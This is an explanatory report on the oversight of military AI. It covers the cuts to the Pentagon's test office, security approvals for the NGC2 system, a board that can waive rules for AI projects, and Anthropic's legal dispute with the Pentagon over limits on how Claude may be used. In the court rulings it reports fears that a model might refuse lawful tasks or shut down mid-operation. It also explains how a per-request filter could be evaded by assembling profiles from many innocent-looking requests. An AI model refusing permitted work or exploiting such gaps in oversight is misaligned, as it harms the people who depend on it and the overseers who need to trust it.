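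Haddon-Cave recommended a separate regulator, and in 2010 the ministry created the Military Aviation Authority. It writes the safety rules for military flying, checks that units and companies follow them, and certifies new types of aircraft. The ministry also set up an autonomous accident investigation branch in 2011, so that commanders no longer judge their own crews' crashes.

An engineer with results like EDS-Scicon's could now report them to a regulator that isn't responsible for delivering helicopters. But the regulator is part of the ministry, and duty holders in the armed forces still decide whether their own aircraft are safe enough to fly.

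### The Pentagon's test office

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves the plans for operational tests and also has a legal power that Boscombe Down lacked. Under Title 10 of the US Code, the Pentagon cannot make its final decision to take a major weapons programme beyond low-rate production (the limited early batches) until the director has reported the test results to the secretary of defense and the defence committees in Congress.

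The secretary could approve full production immediately after reading in the report that a weapon does not work. But the secretary could not claim ignorance, and Congress would have the same report.

Even the delay has limited effect, because low-rate production can be large. The F-35's full-rate decision came more than four years late, partly because operational tests were unfinished, and Lockheed kept building jets throughout. Software has no production line, and under the Pentagon's software procedure a project like the drone-video model would not normally count as a major weapons programme, so its users would not legally have to wait for a report. The director could still choose to oversee its tests.

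Hegseth cut the office by about half in May 2025. His order allowed 46 staff, down from 94 according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he wrote that an internal review had found redundant, non-essential work there that the law did not require, and that this work was affecting the Pentagon's ability to deploy weapons quickly.

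Hegseth expected to save more than $300 million a year, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*. Removing 48 people would save that much only if each cost over $6 million a year, so most of the savings would have to come from elsewhere. Contractors are a likely source. The order also ended the office's permission to hire the contractors who had filled gaps in its staff's expertise, according to the watchdog group POGO's fact sheet *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*.

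A reasonable argument for a smaller office is that the armed services have their own operational testers, and a second set of reviewers takes time. Critics argue that the services want their own weapons to pass, which is why Congress created the office in 1983. Senator Elizabeth Warren told Hegseth that the decision "will cost service members' lives" (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025)).

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) provides the best evidence on the effects. It counts authorised civilian posts, so its totals differ slightly from the number of people employed.

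| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The Pentagon had restored 15 posts by January 2026, mostly in space and cyber. Land warfare still had only five of its original 19 posts. The GAO reports that the office also shortened its oversight list from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, for several reasons.

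Staff told GAO auditors that they had to oversee more programmes, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both. The staff thought troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. They were not neutral, because many of their colleagues had just lost their jobs, but the GAO itself concluded that the cuts had reduced how many programmes the office could oversee and how closely. A stoppage on a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months.

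The staff also feared that the services could use the "middle tier", a faster procedure for building prototypes and fielding equipment, to avoid some operational tests. The GAO suggested considering whether to explicitly require the office to oversee programmes that use it.

Full production must still wait for a report, but the cuts may change what the report contains. A tester who has too many programmes and does not know the technology can approve a weak test plan or miss a serious fault.

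### The authority to operate

Before software runs on a military network, it needs an authority to operate. The programme's staff describe the system and its security measures, assessors test them, and the staff list any unfixed weaknesses with a date for fixing each one. An authorizing official then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The official can approve the system, approve it with conditions, allow it only for tests, or refuse. If the official refuses, a new system can't go on the network, and one that is already running has to come off.

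A programme manager who meets a refusal cannot just add a few precautions and carry on, as the British ministry did with the Chinook. The manager has to fix the weakness or persuade someone more senior to step in. Senior officials can do so because they appoint authorizing officials and can replace them. Like a technical authority, an authorizing official is often safer refusing, because the official is likely to be blamed for a break-in but not for a delay.

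This approval mainly covers whether an intruder could steal data, tamper with the system or shut it down. A drone-video model that mistakes ambulances for military trucks could pass every check, because the mistake doesn't involve an intruder. The official with the strongest power to refuse therefore isn't checking for the kind of problem that worries the model's engineers.

Security and safety overlap in systems that help direct weapons. The Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders, and artillery units use it. Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, won a $100 million contract in July 2025 to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies. Anduril said a version was working in a field test eight weeks later (BNN Bloomberg (2025)).

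On September 5, 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, an authorizing official in the office of the Army's chief technology officer, wrote a critical internal memo about the prototype. Reuters' *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system very high risk* (2025) describes its main findings. Any authorised user could access sensitive classified information, whether or not they needed it, and the system kept no log of what users did. It also ran third-party applications that had not been through an Army security assessment. One had 25 high-severity vulnerabilities, and three others each had more than 200 still to be assessed.

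Mike Stone of Reuters quotes the memo: "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing". The Army also could not verify that the software was secure. Chiulli advised treating the prototype as "very high risk", because an enemy could probably get in and stay there unnoticed. In a war, an intruder might learn where every connected unit was.

The memo became public in early October, and Palantir's shares fell by more than 7%. In a later version of Stone's report, Anduril said the memo described an outdated state of the programme. *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’*, a Particle.news digest of press reports, reports two other replies. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. Leo Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, said the team had resolved most of the problems within days or weeks, though one application still needed work.

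If Garciga is right, the memo worked well. A supervised exercise with a prototype is a sensible place to find a flaw that lets anyone read everything, and the developers started repairs at once. A warning from someone who can refuse to sign off also tends to get quick attention. But the public evidence for the repairs comes from the Army and its contractors, who all wanted the programme to continue.

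The memo did not noticeably slow the programme. Eleven days after Chiulli wrote it, an artillery battery fired live howitzer rounds in the prototype's first field test. A second test followed in October (Washington Technology, *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time*, 2025). In June 2026 the Army chose Anduril, with Palantir, to provide the system's common data layer, the first major award beyond the prototype (Breaking Defense, 2026). After larger exercises in July, Army leaders called NGC2 "ready to scale" (U.S. Army, *Army leaders*).

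The Army was also making it easier to change such software. While the memo was in the news, Garciga told Reuters that the Palantir cloud service NGC2 relies on might receive a "continuous authority to operate" the following week. This means an authorizing official approves how a company builds, tests and monitors its software, and the company can then release updates without a full new approval each time. Security fixes reach soldiers sooner, but the official no longer examines each update before its release and has to notice a bad one afterwards and withdraw the approval.

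### Speed and waivers in the January 2026 memo

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Pentagon (Department of War (2026)). It requires contracts to allow "any lawful use" of a model, the term that Anthropic would not accept. It also calls for the Pentagon to be able to deploy the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release. That is a short time to test a model on classified networks, and field tests in conditions such as snow would be even harder to fit in.

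The strategy also creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. In a speech three days later, Hegseth listed the authority to operate and "test and evaluation" among the barriers that the Pentagon would now treat as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". He described a "SWAT team" that has the same waiver power and can refer any other cause of delay to the deputy secretary (Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*).

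A board that meets every month could quickly settle disputes that delay security approvals. A unit can wait months because two offices disagree about a form, and before this memo it may have been nobody's job to resolve the disagreement.

Many safety rules come from Pentagon policy rather than statute. They include most of the detailed procedure for an authority to operate, the signatures that MIL-STD-882 requires for serious and high risks, the senior reviews of autonomous weapons, and the September 2026 rule on changes that AI tools make to safety-critical functions. If the board has the power that GovCIO Media & Research describes, it could waive any of these for an AI project, but it could not waive the test director's report on major weapons programmes, which the law protects. An authorizing official who refuses to sign may then have to defend the refusal to a board whose purpose is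 to remove delays.

Reporting lines make refusing harder for some officials. Hegseth assigned the team that removes barriers to the office of the under secretary for research and engineering, who now also oversees Maven's authorizing official. That official can still refuse, but doing so would delay a project when the under secretary's office has orders to speed projects up.

There is little public evidence of the memo's effect so far. NGC2 won its production award five months later, but the Army was already moving fast before January, and nothing published connects the award to a waiver. The cuts to the test office also came before the memo. A list of the board's waivers, with the reason for each, would show whether the board is mostly removing duplicate paperwork or overruling testers.

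## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over limits on use

The Pentagon's waiver board can set aside the Pentagon's own rules, but not the terms of a supplier's contract. Anthropic insisted on contract terms that banned the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. By March 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon were in court over those terms.

The best account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's August 2026 order in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. She based it on emails, memos and sworn statements, and the two sides agreed on most of the facts.

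### From a $200 million agreement to an ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic to support Top Secret projects after vetting it for 18 months, and the $200 million agreement followed in July 2025. Anthropic's usage policy for military work was already looser than its ordinary one. By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, but the policy had always barred the two uses in dispute. Until March 2026, the Pentagon had not identified any supply chain risk in dealing with the company.

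The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. From December 4 to March 4, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Under Secretary Emil Michael. During that period, Hegseth's January AI strategy made "any lawful use" compulsory in such contracts, which presumably made it hard for Michael to grant an exception.

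An "any lawful use" clause removes the supplier's own limits and commits the Pentagon only to obeying the law, which it has to do anyway. The law can also allow more than current Pentagon policy does. For example, senior reviews of autonomous weapons are required by Pentagon policy, not by law. Under such a contract, officials could relax that policy and use Claude in new ways without asking Anthropic.

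Both sides also argued in public. Amodei published a long essay in January calling for firm limits on both uses and discussed the subject with the New York Times in February. Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

On February 24 Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, met Hegseth. According to Heck's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said many other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without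 the limits.

Judge Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treats the company as essential to it. In a public reply on February 26, Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not a private company, makes military decisions, but he said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

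### The announcements and the designations

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency on social media to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also barred any company that did business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, the ban would have stopped a shipyard with military contracts from using Claude even to check invoices.

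Agencies acted quickly. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy, sent Anthropic stop-work orders. State Department officials told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic and remove it as a subcontractor. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and cut its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

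Michael's four-page risk memo is dated March 2, the first business day after the posts. On March 3, Hegseth signed formal designations under two different laws. Anthropic received notice on March 4, but it told the appeals court in its brief that one of the two determinations did not reach it until March 19, ten days after it had sued (Anthropic, 2026).

On the morning of March 4, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Judge Lin found this hard to reconcile with Michael's memo, which had called Anthropic hostile and an unacceptable threat to national security. An official who suspected a company of planning sabotage would be unlikely to rush to sign a deal with it, though he might want a deal with a company he merely distrusted.

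### The Pentagon's argument

The Pentagon has a stronger case than the one it made in its social media posts. Commanders need to know in advance which tools they can use. A term like "mass surveillance" is imprecise, and a supplier could interpret it more strictly than the Pentagon's lawyers do. If the two disagreed during an operation, the officers in charge would have to either risk breaching a contract or give up a tool their plans relied on. These officers already answer to Congress, the courts and elected leaders, while Anthropic's managers are unelected.

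Michael also cited two incidents. At a meeting on December 4, he said, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. In his memo he called this a demand for an approval role in operational decisions. His alarm is understandable, because an officer whose base is under attack by a swarm of drones cannot wait for the company to answer a call.

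In the other incident, an Anthropic executive, whom Michael did not name, questioned the use of Claude in a military operation while talking to a software vendor that supported it. Michael said the existing contract clearly allowed that use. He worried that a company that questioned one operation might interfere with the next.

Thayer (2026) supports the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He writes that a company may criticise the government and refuse to do business with it, but that a vendor that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty about a tool that a mission may depend on.

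Both incidents are weaker evidence than Michael suggested. The telephone call was part of an offer to relax the limits, and without that offer the Pentagon would have had no exceptions. A call was still a bad way to handle an emergency, and the two sides could have agreed on exceptions in advance. Michael identified no step that Anthropic took to stop the operation, and before February 27 Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. The record also doesn't show whether the executive doubted the operation's legality, its morality, or Claude's ability to do the job. If the doubt was about Claude's ability, the executive was raising a safety question that the Pentagon should have wanted to hear.

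### Anthropic's argument

Amodei told Michael that, based on its training and testing, Claude was not safe to use for lethal autonomous warfare or surveillance. He said it was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be extremely serious, and that in surveillance it might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

He also argued that existing law was not written for what AI can do. Suppose an agency lawfully holds millions of phone locations, purchases and licence plate sightings. A team of analysts could use those records to study a few hundred people, while a model might profile everyone in a city over a weekend, and each step could be legal. A contract allowing "any lawful use" would not prevent this.

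Amodei wrote on January 15 that Anthropic's proposals came from its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that it was not second-guessing the Pentagon's operational expertise. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. This offer is a good but incomplete answer to the charge that Anthropic wanted a veto. A company that helps its customer leave cannot block the customer's plans for long, but moving classified systems to a new model can take months.

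Besides its technical argument, Anthropic said that dropping the limits would contradict its deeply held values and undermine its founding purpose. This makes it harder to tell what would have changed its mind. If reliability were the only problem, a good enough test result should have ended the dispute over autonomous weapons. Judge Lin recorded what Anthropic believed about Claude's reliability but did not have to decide whether that belief was correct.

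Former service secretaries and retired senior military officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic in March, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### Two laws with different definitions

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Hegseth had used two laws. One is section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, which Congress wrote in 2010, when it feared that a global technology industry had left the Pentagon's networks open to attack. Just Security describes the law as a narrow power to override the usual contracting process to protect the military's most sensitive systems.

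The other is section 4713 of Title 41 of the U.S. Code, *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It covers all executive agencies, and the legal blog Notice & Comment calls it rarely used. Before acting, an agency head normally has to get a recommendation from the agency's acquisition and information chiefs and give notice of that recommendation. Hegseth used an exception for urgent national security interests.

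| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Who can use the law | The secretary of defense | The head of any executive agency |
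| Court that reviewed the designation | US District Court for the Northern District of California | US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Unlawful (August 27, 2026) | Lawful, by two votes to one (September 25, 2026) |

A company that means no harm can't easily be an adversary that subverts a system, but it is much less clear whether such a company can "manipulate" a product. The second case depended largely on that word.

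### The California judgment

Judge Lin held that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252. Congress aimed the law at hidden acts such as planting malicious code. Anthropic had stated its limits openly and argued for them in contract talks. She reasoned that if a supplier counted as an adversary whenever it was stubborn or asked awkward questions, the definition would no longer restrict anyone.

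The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Its regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote the assessment while negotiating the contract. The law requires the secretary to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work. Hegseth sent six identical letters to congressional committees, but none discussed any such measures. An obvious alternative was to end the agreement and accept Amodei's offer of help with switching to another provider.

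The judge also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to due process by publicly labelling it a security risk without first giving it a chance to respond. A response might have mattered, because the company could have corrected the mistaken idea in Michael's memo that it could disable a deployed model.

Judge Lin's free speech finding was the most serious for the government. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's actions would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for those actions. The government could still win by showing that it would have acted the same way without the speech. It argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract term quietly. The judge was not persuaded. Hegseth's post had attacked the company's "arrogance" and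 rhetoric, and Michael's memo listed Anthropic's hostility in the press among the reasons the risk had grown.

The judge ruled partly against Anthropic, rejecting its claim that the president's order exceeded his constitutional powers and finding for several agencies that had taken no final action against the company. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for his ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic, though he had never withdrawn it.

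Judge Lin struck down the section 3252 designation and blocked the wider bans, but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier through ordinary procurement.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The appeals court had been more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. In April its three judges refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while they considered the case. They weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war (Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*). At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was still unpredictable, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). In early June the Pentagon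 reconsidered the designation and upheld it (Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*).

Katsas wrote the September 25 ruling, and Rao joined him. According to National Law Review, they reasoned that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude's design and operation by training it to refuse some tasks. According to an Associated Press story on myMotherLode, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, the two judges had no reason to doubt the company's noble intentions, but they held that the legal definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

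They also accepted Hegseth's claim that milder measures would not work, because checking each use of Claude separately would have been slow, expensive and uncertain. They doubted that the designation had hurt Anthropic's reputation more than an ordinary termination for the same reasons would have, and noted that the company's reported valuation had since passed $900 billion. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that Katsas wrote that Hegseth had raised the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing important operations to fail.

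Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She concluded that "otherwise manipulate" covers only hostile or deceptive acts, because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". Courts often read lists this way. For example, a rule against anyone who might vandalise, maliciously damage or otherwise tamper with a car is probably not aimed at a manufacturer that fits a speed limiter and describes it in the manual. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her as saying that the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary says she argued that Anthropic did fit the definition, which is the opposite of her view and probably a typing error.

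Henderson's argument seems stronger, because the majority's reading covers so much ordinary business. National Law Review points out that a software company might now count as a supply chain risk if it can send out updates or cut off customers who don't pay. The majority would answer that Congress chose the broad words "any person" and "manipulate", and that the secretary must still find the risk significant before he acts.

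Anthropic's two bans were terms in a contract, while Claude's refusals are trained into the model. In the ruling, the majority connected the two because it feared that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to prevent uses that the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary.

### Where the courts really disagree

The D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California judgment, and the two rulings do not conflict on the definitions. But the wording of the two laws does not explain why the courts also reached opposite conclusions on free speech and due process.

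On free speech, Judge Lin and the D.C. Circuit majority drew different conclusions from the same history. Judge Lin noted that Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years without any sign of distrust, which suggested to her that the limits had not provoked the punishment. The majority noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without retaliation. This suggested to them that its speech was not the reason for the punishment, and they concluded that the contract dispute was.

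By February 2026, the refusal and the public criticism had become hard to separate. The contract dispute adequately explains why the Pentagon wanted to stop using Claude, but it doesn't explain well why shipyards and banks were banned from dealing with Anthropic, a ban that was part of the California case. The two rulings on speech therefore contradict each other less than they seem to, though Michael's own complaints about the press are still a problem for the majority's position.

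In their due process rulings, Judge Lin and the D.C. Circuit majority disagreed about urgency. Judge Lin relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from August 18, which required the government to warn the company Hesai before labelling it a Chinese military company. Five weeks later, the D.C. Circuit majority held that the Pentagon had a legitimate need to act quickly against Anthropic and could hear its objections afterwards. Anthropic had pointed out that the Pentagon wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months, which seems inconsistent with an urgent threat. The point is fair but not decisive, because removing a tool overnight from units that rely on it could also be dangerous.

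For now, both rulings apply. The Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in Pentagon work, but it can't enforce the wider bans. The exclusion applies to individual contractors through FAR clause 52.204-30, which covers products used "as part of the performance of the contract". The clause is hard to apply when a defence company uses accounting software with Claude inside it and the same accountants handle both military and civilian work. Some contractors will probably remove Anthropic's products completely to be safe, according to National Law Review.

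On October 13 Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the judges will probably agree, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and a rehearing would not guarantee that Anthropic wins.

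### What other suppliers are asked to accept

Hegseth's January strategy applies to every AI supplier, so OpenAI, Google and xAI face the same "any lawful use" clause in new Pentagon contracts. He told Amodei that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Suppliers that accept the clause can still differ in what they build into their products.

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer". In an internal memo published by The Information, a technology news site, Amodei reportedly dismissed this as "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about it. Anthropic had just lost the Pentagon's business to OpenAI, so there is reason for some caution about his judgement.

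Judge Lin's order does not describe how the safety layer works, but the term usually means software that checks a model's inputs or outputs. Unlike Anthropic's contract terms, such a layer could block a request at the moment a user makes it. How much protection it gives depends on who controls it. OpenAI may be able to see and stop a forbidden use if it runs the layer itself, but if the Pentagon runs it on its own network, officials may be able to loosen it or turn it off.

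The two approaches also fail in different ways. A contract term can prohibit a purpose, such as mass surveillance, but it depends on the customer to comply. A filter works without the customer's cooperation, but because it checks each request separately, it could miss someone assembling profiles of a whole city through thousands of innocent-looking requests, each about one person.

A supplier that signs the Pentagon's clause and adds a filter may still face Anthropic's problem. If the filter blocks a lawful request, the Pentagon could say the supplier has broken its promise. Under the D.C. Circuit majority's reading of section 4713, a filter that changes what a product will do might also "manipulate" it. The Pentagon would probably not exclude a supplier it was happy with, but the supplier would be relying on the Pentagon's goodwill.

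### Whether the limits make deployment safer

In both rulings, the judges decided what the government may do to a supplier that insists on limits. They did not decide whether Claude is reliable enough to choose targets, or whether preventing it from doing so would save lives. Whether such limits reduce accidents depends partly on what the Pentagon would do instead.

Whether Anthropic's limit prevents targeting mistakes depends on how the Pentagon responds. In a hypothetical example, Claude acting alone picks the wrong target five times in 1,000, a rival model acting alone does so ten times, and a well-trained team using Claude only for advice does so twice. If the limit led the Pentagon to keep the team in charge, it would prevent three mistakes per 1,000 targets. If the Pentagon instead bought the rival model and let it act alone, the limit would lead to five more. The court record contains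 no real figures for these error rates. The Pentagon could produce some by testing several models on the same simulated targets, and publishing even a summary would do more to settle the question of reliability than another year of lawsuits.

The limits had some value even though Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them. Military lawyers read contracts, and an officer who knows that a use is forbidden may choose another tool. The Pentagon was determined to remove the limits, which suggests that it expected to follow them if they stayed.

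The limits also did not address most of the danger. If the drone-video model mistakes an ambulance for a military truck and a tired analyst approves the strike, Anthropic's two terms would allow it, because a person chose the target and the strike did not involve spying on Americans. Requirements on testing, error reports and the time an analyst gets to check each label would address this kind of mistake more directly. The Pentagon might also accept them more easily, because they restrict how it uses a model rather than what it may use the model for.

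The dispute itself created some risks. Pentagon offices have to replace a model they knew with one whose mistakes are unfamiliar. Suppliers have also learned that a public argument about safety can threaten billions of dollars in revenue. Under *Boyle*, a company gains some protection by warning the government of a danger, but under the D.C. Circuit ruling, it may lose all its Pentagon business if it builds a limit into its product. A cautious company lawyer might now advise putting the engineers' warning in writing and then signing the contract for any lawful use.

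## What technical staff can do when they are overruled

Engineers whose warning has failed to change a decision can still put their objection on record, report the danger to an outside official, resign and explain why, or refuse the work together with colleagues. The later steps usually require more personal sacrifice, and the law mainly protects the first two.

### Recorded dissent

Some American agencies have a formal procedure that requires the agency to answer a written objection, called a differing professional opinion. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civilian reactors, employees and contractors can use it to challenge a position the agency has already adopted. A separate process covers positions still in draft.

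Under the rules the NRC (2023) approved, engineers normally talk to their managers first. If that fails, they file a form that describes the agency's position and explains why they think it is wrong, what could happen and what they would do instead. An official screens the form and may try to settle the dispute quickly. If the dispute isn't settled, the agency appoints a panel, normally of three experts, including one from a list the engineer can supply. The engineer's immediate supervisor cannot chair the panel.

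The panel only advises. The head of the office that issued the disputed document usually makes the decision and can reject the panel's recommendations. An employee can appeal to the agency's top manager or, in some cases, to the commissioners, but a contractor cannot. Engineers who lose must still do any work that follows from the decision.

The Department of Energy (DOE), whose laboratories design American nuclear warheads, wrote a stronger version. DOE's *Differing Professional Opinions for Technical Issues Involving Environmental, Safety, and Health* (2011) covers anyone working on a DOE project, including subcontractors' staff. An official needs an under secretary's agreement to depart from the panel's recommendation. The under secretary can also stop or curtail the work during the dispute. If an objection involves imminent danger, the official who receives it must tell the managers in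 charge immediately.

| Stage | NRC target, 2023 (business days) | DOE standard schedule (working days) |
|---|---|---|
| Screen the objection | 10 | 10 |
| Try for a quick settlement | 10 | No separate stage |
| Appoint the panel | 10 | 25 |
| Panel reports | 75 | 40 |
| Official decides | 30 | 15 |
| Total | 135 | 90 |
| Time allowed to file an appeal | 15 | 35 |
| Senior official rules on the appeal | 77 | 45 |

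Even on schedule, an NRC objection that went to appeal could take 227 business days, or more than ten months, which may be too slow to matter. When an emergency generator exploded during a test run at Palo Verde, a nuclear plant in Arizona, the licence allowed the reactor to run for only 10 days without it. The owner asked for 21 days and then 62. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) reports that the NRC approved the requests and that agency staff filed differing opinions against the approvals. On the 135-day timetable, the staff would have received an answer months after the 62 days ran out.

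A late answer to an objection can still correct the record. After an illegal shipment from Columbia Generating Station, a plant in Washington state, someone at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) objected to the agency's review of the plant's response. In the NRC's *Columbia Generating Station White Finding DPO Panel Report* (2018), the panel upheld at least one of the objections and wrote that it "could not understand the rationale" for accepting that the plant had searched widely enough for related problems.

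In March 2026 the NRC cut its target for resolving staff objections to between 11 and 21 business days. According to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), a new screening tool ranks each objection by its importance to safety, and reviewers work on nothing else until they finish. Staff use the agency's two objection procedures about ten times a year or fewer. Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, said that past cases had moved slowly and that many had little safety significance. An engineer facing a deployment date would certainly prefer an answer before that date. The NRC had tried the new timetable on only two objections, both to draft positions. Panels once had 75 days to write their reports, and the whole process must now finish within 21 business days.

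The DOE's procedure for differing opinions may no longer exist. In February 2026 it was still in the latest edition of a list of standards kept by the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal watchdog (DNFSB, 2026). In August, DOE's *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026) announced new rules for the department's laboratories, promising fewer "unnecessary barriers" and continued protection for workers and the public. Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026) reports that about 58 directives were revised or cancelled. Five days after the announcement, the order on differing opinions was removed from the contract for Fermilab, a physics laboratory near Chicago (Fermilab, *FFDG Prime Contract Appendix I Section J9*).

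That suggests the department has cancelled the order. Other laboratories would keep the duty until their own contracts changed, because cancelling a DOE directive does not by itself alter a contract that includes it. Fermilab's contract still includes a general programme for employee concerns. DOE's new order, *Scientific Integrity* (2026), bars staff from suppressing alternative scientific opinions. This protects an engineer with such an opinion, but the old order also required an official to answer it by a set date.

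The Pentagon appears to have no department-wide equivalent for software. MIL-STD-882 does not require anyone to convene independent experts or reply to the engineers who recorded a hazard. If the drone-video model's developers had found the ambulance fault in October, they would have had a decision in November under the NRC's new schedule, but not until February under the DOE's, when most of the winter had passed.

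### Whistleblower law

An engineer who gets no answer inside the project can take the warning outside it. American law limits how an employer may respond, and different statutes cover company staff and civil servants.

Section 4701 of Title 10, U.S. Code, *Contractor employees*, bars Pentagon contractors and subcontractors from dismissing, demoting or otherwise punishing employees for telling certain people about some kinds of wrongdoing or danger. The Pentagon's purchasing rule, *203.903 Policy*, covers reports of gross mismanagement of a contract, gross waste, abuse of authority, breaches of law related to a contract, and "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". An engineer who reasonably believed the report is protected even if it turns out to be wrong.

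*NDAA Whistleblower Protection Law*, a guide from Zuckerman Law, a firm that represents whistleblowers, says that to count as substantial and specific, a warning should describe the harm, how likely it is and when it may occur. A memo calling the drone-video model "unreliable in winter" might fail that test. A stronger memo would say that the model labelled 30 of 200 ambulances in snow as military trucks, that analysts have 20 seconds to check each label, and that a command in the Arctic will start using the model in December. Even then, a company's lawyer could argue that an ambulance crew in a foreign war is not part of the "public" Congress meant.

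The choice of recipient matters as much as the wording. The law protects reports to

- a member or committee of Congress,
- an inspector general or the GAO,
- a federal employee responsible for overseeing or managing the contract,
- the Justice Department or another law enforcement agency,
- a court or grand jury, and
- someone at the company whose job includes investigating or dealing with misconduct.

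Journalists are not on the list. If the developer's engineers phone a government tester about the ambulances, they are protected only if the tester's job includes overseeing or managing the contract. Emailing the contracting officer would be safer.

A company cannot normally defend a reprisal against an engineer by saying that a Pentagon official asked for it. It can if the official had the authority to give a binding order and left the company no discretion. This exception could matter a great deal, because the official with that authority may run the programme that the engineer embarrassed.

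Employees who suffer reprisals can complain to the Pentagon's inspector general within three years. If they get no relief, they can eventually sue. They can win at most reinstatement and money, and the military can go on using the model throughout the process.

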